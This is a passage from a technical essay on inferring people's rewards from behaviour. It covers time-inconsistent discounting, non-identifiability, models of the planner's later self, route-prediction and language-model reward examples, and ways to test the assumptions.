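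The remaining ambiguity matters when someone uses the inferred rewards with a different discount function. Suppose the gym pays new members 100 for joining and takes 200 from them at the next step, whether they exercise or go home. In this example, a reward one step away has a weight of one half, so the payment and the charge cancel, and all three agents behave as before. For an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9, however, these payments lower the value of buying a membership and exercising from 8.9 to −71.1, so the best policy is now to go home. The observer cannot tell from behaviour which set of rewards is true, or therefore whether a consistent planner should join.

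Theorem 9 extends this result from the gym to every such environment in which actions can change the chance of reaching at least one later state. Unless γ equals the weight that the person gives a reward one step away, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The gym member gives such a reward a weight of 0.5, so the theorem applies to every other value of γ. Theorem 8 covers more discount functions but fewer environments. If a person's discounting departs from the exponential form at any delay that can occur, then in at least one environment their behaviour does not determine the exponentially optimal policy.

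The same problem arises with an exponential discounter if the observer uses a different γ, but the observer can avoid it by using the person's own γ. A hyperbolic discounter has no single γ, so the observer must either reproduce the person's inconsistency or find another way to narrow down the rewards, such as ruling out payments as large as 100 and 200.

### Does a preference for simple explanations help?

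In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest of the remaining explanations does not work in general. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, their term for the behavioural model, and let both take any form.

Several very simple explanations fit a gym member who usually goes home. The member may be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do. They may want nothing and have a planner that produces the same actions whatever the reward. Or they may be trying to get as little reward as possible, which fits equally well if the signs of the first explanation's rewards are reversed. Each explanation takes little more space to write down than the behaviour itself. An accurate account of the member's wishes and weaknesses may well be longer, because it contains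 information that the behaviour alone does not.

These explanations lead to very different advice. More observations of the same kind don't help to choose between them, because each explanation already fits all possible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply.

The economists' results suggest that fairly modest assumptions can remove most of the absurd explanations. If the observer accepts that the tenant has quasi-hyperbolic discounting and Gumbel shocks, the observer can again use simplicity to choose between explanations. Present bias explains the tenant's behaviour with the same reward every month, while an exponential explanation needs rewards that change as the lease runs out. Other evidence can also help, as the beliefs about malaria did in Odisha. Asking people before they join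 a gym how often they expect to exercise could separate naive members from sophisticated ones, though it would not settle whether the self who wants to exercise or the self who wants to go home should count.

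## When does a wrong model of the later self do harm, and what reduces it?

An observer who can't tell what kind of later self a person expects may not need to, because some uses of an inferred reward still work when the observer guesses wrong.

In the earlier example, the demonstrator can stop or go on to ten options worth 0 each, and stops 21% of the time. With β and γ at 1, an observer who assumes a soft-optimal later self infers that Stop is worth 1, while one who assumes a hard-optimal or self-averaging later self infers that it is worth −1.30.

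The three observers are equally good at predicting or copying the demonstrator in the same setting, since they all reproduce the 21%. They also agree about some changes to the setting. If someone adds a payment worth 1 to Stop, each observer adds 1 to the value of Stop, leaves the value of Go unchanged, and predicts that the demonstrator will stop 42% of the time.

The predictions differ once the later options change. The table adds two such changes. In one, nine of the ten options disappear. In the other, all ten remain but nine become worse by 2.

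| Later self assumed | Inferred value of Stop | Stops now | Stop pays 1 more | Nine options removed | Nine options made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-optimal | −1.30 | 21% | 42% | 21% | 21% |
| Self-averaging | −1.30 | 21% | 42% | 21% | 45% |
| Soft-optimal | 1.00 | 21% | 42% | 73% | 55% |

A hard-optimal later self's value depends only on the best option, which neither change affects. A self-averaging one's value stays the same when it loses nine duplicates, but falls when those nine become worse, because it expects to pick one of them 55% of the time. The soft-optimal one loses entropy in both cases. Whichever row describes the demonstrator, an observer using either of the other two will make at least one wrong prediction.

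Acting on the demonstrator's behalf is riskier still, because the observers disagree before anything changes. Each time it acts, a machine that always chooses Go loses the demonstrator 1 unit if Stop is really worth 1, and one that always chooses Stop loses 1.30 if Stop is really worth −1.30.

To judge whether a change is good for someone, we need the correct reward and, as with closing the right turn, an explanation of the noise in their choices. Suppose the soft-optimal observer is right about the choices. If they vary because of passing tastes, removing the nine options leaves the demonstrator worse off by 1.23. If they vary because of mistakes, removing the options raises the demonstrator's expected reward by 0.52, because the demonstrator then stops more often.

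Economists make a similar distinction. Rawat and Rust explain that a model that only summarises past behaviour can predict the effect of a new policy if past policies varied enough, but it can't measure anyone's welfare. The Danish study of car taxes used inferred preferences both to predict behaviour and to measure welfare. It found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would raise revenue, cut carbon dioxide emissions and leave most citizens better off. Denmark could check the effects on revenue and emissions by trying the policy, but the welfare finding would still depend on the model of preferences.

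### Google Maps and the route drivers would have taken

The Google Maps system described in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) predicted drivers' routes better than a system that minimised travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The 16 to 24% improvement in route quality is a relative increase in how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the driver took. The share of exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6% for cars worldwide, and from 44.8% to 55.6% for scooters and other two-wheelers in the test cities.

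Barnes and colleagues model the later self as soft-optimal for the next H road segments and hard-optimal after that. An unlimited H gives the maximum-entropy model, and an H of 1 gives the Boltzmann-rational one. With an H of 10, their planner produced the best routes and trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy model. They suggest that people may consider many routes over a short stretch and approximate the rest.

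The evidence for that is thin. With the most detailed rewards, the mixed model matched 50.3% of car trips exactly, the maximum-entropy model 50.1% and the Boltzmann-rational model 49.9%. For two-wheelers the figures were 55.6%, 54.9% and 55.5%, so the Boltzmann-rational model did better than the maximum-entropy model. Barnes and colleagues call the mixed model's lead statistically significant, but they used a threshold of 0.122, looser than the usual 0.05. Replacing a simple reward function with the most detailed one raised the maximum-entropy model's score for cars by 4.9 points, about twelve times the 0.4-point gap between the best and worst models of the later self.

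Assuming a soft-optimal later self made training unstable when the rewards for driving came close to zero. A small example shows why this can happen. Suppose a driver at a junction can end the trip or go round the block in either direction, with a penalty of c for each loop. The soft value of the junction is −log(1 − 2exp(−c)), which is 1.33 when c is 1 and grows without limit as c falls towards 0.69. Below 0.69, the entropy from circling outweighs the penalty, and the equation has no finite solution. This problem can't arise with a finite H.

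The matching score doesn't test the harder uses. The trips covered two weeks, and Barnes and colleagues split them into training and test sets by date, so the roads and options were nearly the same in both. All the trips came from people using the app's navigation. They presumably had a suggested route on the screen, and some matches may have occurred because they followed it.

One of the learned rewards is clearly not a preference. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the fitted model compensated for this error with a large positive reward for the gated stretch. That reward gives the right prediction today, but it would lead to bad routes if someone started locking the gate. Barnes and colleagues accept that some of their rewards don't reflect what travellers want. This may hardly matter for a navigation app that suggests the route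 most people would take.

### Where language models come in

The soft Bellman equation also appears in the training of language models. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that everything in this decision process is known except the reward.

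Developers often obtain a reward function by asking people to compare pairs of responses and fitting a reward to their answers. They then train the model to earn that reward, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The optimal solution is a soft-optimal policy, with the penalty replacing the entropy bonus. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model's logits, the scores that softmax turns into token probabilities, are soft action values for some reward function. This is true of every language model, however its developers trained it, so we can't infer what a model is for from the fact that it is soft-optimal.

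In the notation used so far, with π_ref for the reference model, they show that

(1/β) log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Adding this up over a complete response cancels every continuation value except the prompt's, which is the same for any two responses to that prompt. So we can compare two finished responses by their rewards alone, without knowing the continuation values.

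*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) gives the underlying reason. If each complete response has a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, the probability of a first token is proportional to the sum of those exponentials over all responses that begin with it. The logarithm of that sum is the token's soft value. The soft Bellman equation therefore follows from the chain rule of probability, and it doesn't require a later self that expects or enjoys anything. The sum is finite because responses have a maximum length and can't loop forever.

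The assumption about the later self is therefore harmless when a model writes text alone and samples in the usual way, but it can matter again in two situations.

In a conversation, or a task in which the model calls other programs, the next state depends on a reply that the model doesn't control, so the continuation values no longer cancel. If the action Go leads to a fair coin toss between rewards of 2 and 0, its value before the toss is 1, so the sum of the log probabilities differs from the actual reward by 1 whichever way the coin lands.

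The other is a change in how the model picks tokens. Suppose the ten-option problem is about generating text, and Stop is a one-token response worth 1. The model gives Stop a probability of 21% and each of the ten longer responses about 8%. A program that always takes the most likely next token will choose Go, which has a probability of 79%, and finish with a response worth 0. The logits were right for a later self that samples at random, which this program doesn't do. Searching for the most likely complete response would find Stop. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simple search of this kind, which tracks several partial responses at once, improved their trained model's output.

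### When the text itself is the demonstration

Other methods infer the reward from text that people or stronger models have written. *rePIRL* (2026) learns from expert solutions to score reasoning steps, and treats the expert as soft-optimal for the current reward. It can't sum over all possible texts during training, so it estimates the sum from samples.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, go further and read a reward directly from an ordinary language model's logits. They assume that the writers of its training text were soft-optimal for some true reward. They accept that even perfect knowledge of the writers' behaviour would not be enough to recover that reward, so they prove a result only about comparisons between responses. Their bound on the error in a preference probability grows with the length of the response. With an entropy weight of 1 and every token's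 log probability within 0.001 of the truth, the bound is 0.25 for a 500-token response.

In their method, the reward of a complete response is its log probability plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so a common response to a prompt scores higher than a rare one. If most writers on a subject repeat the same mistake, it gets a higher reward than the correction, just as the gym member's repeated trips home looked like a dislike of exercise.

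The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal demonstrations and deterministic transitions as the two assumptions behind this approach. Transitions in text generation are deterministic by construction. The assumption of near-optimal demonstrations is a claim about the writers, and it does not follow from the chain rule.

### Learning how someone plans

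An observer who trusts no ready-made behavioural model could try to learn one from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated agents in random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. They used twelve kinds of agent, including optimal, naive, sophisticated and short-sighted ones, each with and without softmax noise. A neural network learned to predict the agent's policy from a grid and a reward function, and the observer then worked backwards through the network to infer unknown rewards.

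In one version, the observer trained the network using known rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids. In the other, the observer knew none of the rewards and first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents. Shah and colleagues scored each method by the percentage of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would earn by optimizing the inferred rewards. Averaged over the twelve agents, the version with known rewards scored 89.5% and the version without them about 86%. The same kind of network scored 79.7% under the assumption that agents were Boltzmann-rational and 67.0% under the assumption that they were optimal. For noisy naive agents, the version with known rewards scored 98.5%, compared with 77.3% under the Boltzmann-rational assumption.

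Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the network's imprecision outweighs what it gains by learning biases. For optimal agents, an exact planner that used the soft Bellman equation scored 98.1%, against 86.9% for the network with known rewards. Their conclusion depends heavily on these optimal agents. Across all twelve kinds of agent, the exact planner averaged only 71.9%. It scored 47.7% on noisy naive agents, but this is poor evidence about time inconsistency, since it scored 96.1% on naive agents without noise and 8.7% on agents with Boltzmann noise and no other bias.

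This remedy needs 7,000 examples with known rewards. Without them, the observer has to assume that people are close to optimal, and the results depend heavily on that assumption. When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on optimal agents, the average score fell to between −4% and 3%. Both versions also assume that someone plans the same way on every similar task.

A specific model of bias requires fewer resources, but it can also be wrong. Shah and colleagues describe a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take, but an observer who attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

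### Learning what someone wrongly believes

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) keeps the soft-optimal later self but lets the demonstrator be wrong about how the world works. The method finds the beliefs that would make sense of the demonstrator's actions in tasks with known rewards, then uses those beliefs to infer rewards in new tasks.

Inferring a person's beliefs about the effects of their actions requires several tasks, because behavior on a single task can be explained trivially by supposing the person believes every action leads straight to the goal. In a simulated grid, maximum causal entropy inference failed when it assumed that the agent knew the true rules, but recovered accurate rewards when it used the learned beliefs. Learning beliefs and rewards together, with no known rewards, worked much less well.

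Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game where the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Their actions suited a slower game better than the real one. Reddy and colleagues built an assistant that inferred where each player seemed to expect the craft to go and chose the thrusters that would take it there. With its help, players landed more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

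This shows that the learned beliefs are useful, though the players may not have held them. Someone who understands the game perfectly but reacts slowly might also play as if the game were slower, and Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the rules but plan with a simplified model of them. The belief models were small, with at most seven parameters in the continuous tasks.

Naivety is also a false belief, but about one's own later choices. The method doesn't cover it, because the soft Bellman equation still assumes that players forecast their own choices correctly.

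### Known rewards, changed settings and direct questions

Outside knowledge about rewards can reduce some of the same harm with less effort. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows how little an observer needs if the soft-optimal model is right. The log-probability rewards mentioned earlier can stand in for the true ones. In the ten-option problem, they are −1.54 for Stop, −0.24 for Go and −2.30 for each later option. Stopping is therefore worth 1 more than going and then taking a later option, which matches the true difference. With nine of the later options removed, these rewards still correctly predict 73% stopping.

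The stand-in rewards give wrong predictions if Go leads somewhere else. If Go skips the ten options and leads straight to an ending worth 0, the demonstrator should stop 73% of the time. Under the stand-in rewards, however, going is worth −0.24 and stopping −1.54, so the predicted chance of stopping is 21%. To handle such changes, the observer has to use other knowledge to fix one reward in each state, for instance by giving the option of doing nothing a reward of 0.

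Knowing that Go and the ten options are all worth 0 isn't enough to identify the right model of the later self, because an observer who assumes a hard-optimal later self can still fit the data by inferring −1.30 for Stop. But if the observer also learns from another source that Stop is worth 1, perhaps because it pays a known wage, only the soft-optimal model fits the 21%. If the reward taken as known is wrong, it can distort the estimates of the others or lead the observer to reject the right model.

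Records from several environments can help in a similar way, as the table of changed options showed, provided people's preferences and ways of planning stay the same. The nine options must also be separate to the demonstrator, not just on the observer's map. Environments often change without an experiment. Road closures, for example, would give a route model a harder test than next week's ordinary traffic.

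Asking people is the most direct remedy. When people compare two finished outcomes, they have no later choice to make, so their answer doesn't depend on a later self. Li and colleagues note that collecting such comparisons for language models is slow and expensive. Two questions would help distinguish the three kinds of driver. We could first ask how often they expect to turn right at the junction. A driver with a hard-optimal later self would answer "never", while self-averaging and soft-optimal drivers would both say about 12% of the time. We could then ask whether they would like the council to close that turn. The self-averaging driver would gain 0.24 from the closure, and the soft-optimal driver would lose 0.13.

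People can misjudge their own habits, and the errors in valuing gym contracts suggest that they will sometimes say yes to almost anything. If people are time-inconsistent, their answer may also depend on when the observer asks. They can sincerely give one answer the week before and another at the gym door.

### A check before using the reward

An observer who wants to do more than predict behaviour in the same setting can check the later self in four steps:

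1. Fit the same records with a hard-optimal, a self-averaging and a soft-optimal later self, using the same reward features each time. Where temptation is plausible, add a naive and a sophisticated one.
2. Compare what the fitted rewards recommend. The numbers can differ through potential shaping alone, which is harmless while the setting and the discount factor stay the same. If every version recommends the same action by a comfortable margin, the choice among these later selves doesn't matter for that decision.
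3. If the recommendations differ, find a change to the later options for which the models predict different behaviour. Write the predictions down, then observe what people do. In the ten-option problem, removing nine options separates the soft-optimal model from the other two, and making nine options worse separates those two from each other. About 30 choices after each change would usually be enough.
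4. If none of the models predicts the new behaviour, suspect the reward features and the map as well as the later self. If no such change is available, ask the person, or keep to actions that all the fitted rewards support.

In the gym example, the change in step 3 could be the switch to memberships that commit the buyer to exercise. The maximum-entropy observer predicts that sales would fall. The gym would find out whether they did within a few dozen customers, before anyone used the inferred rewards to advise people against exercise.
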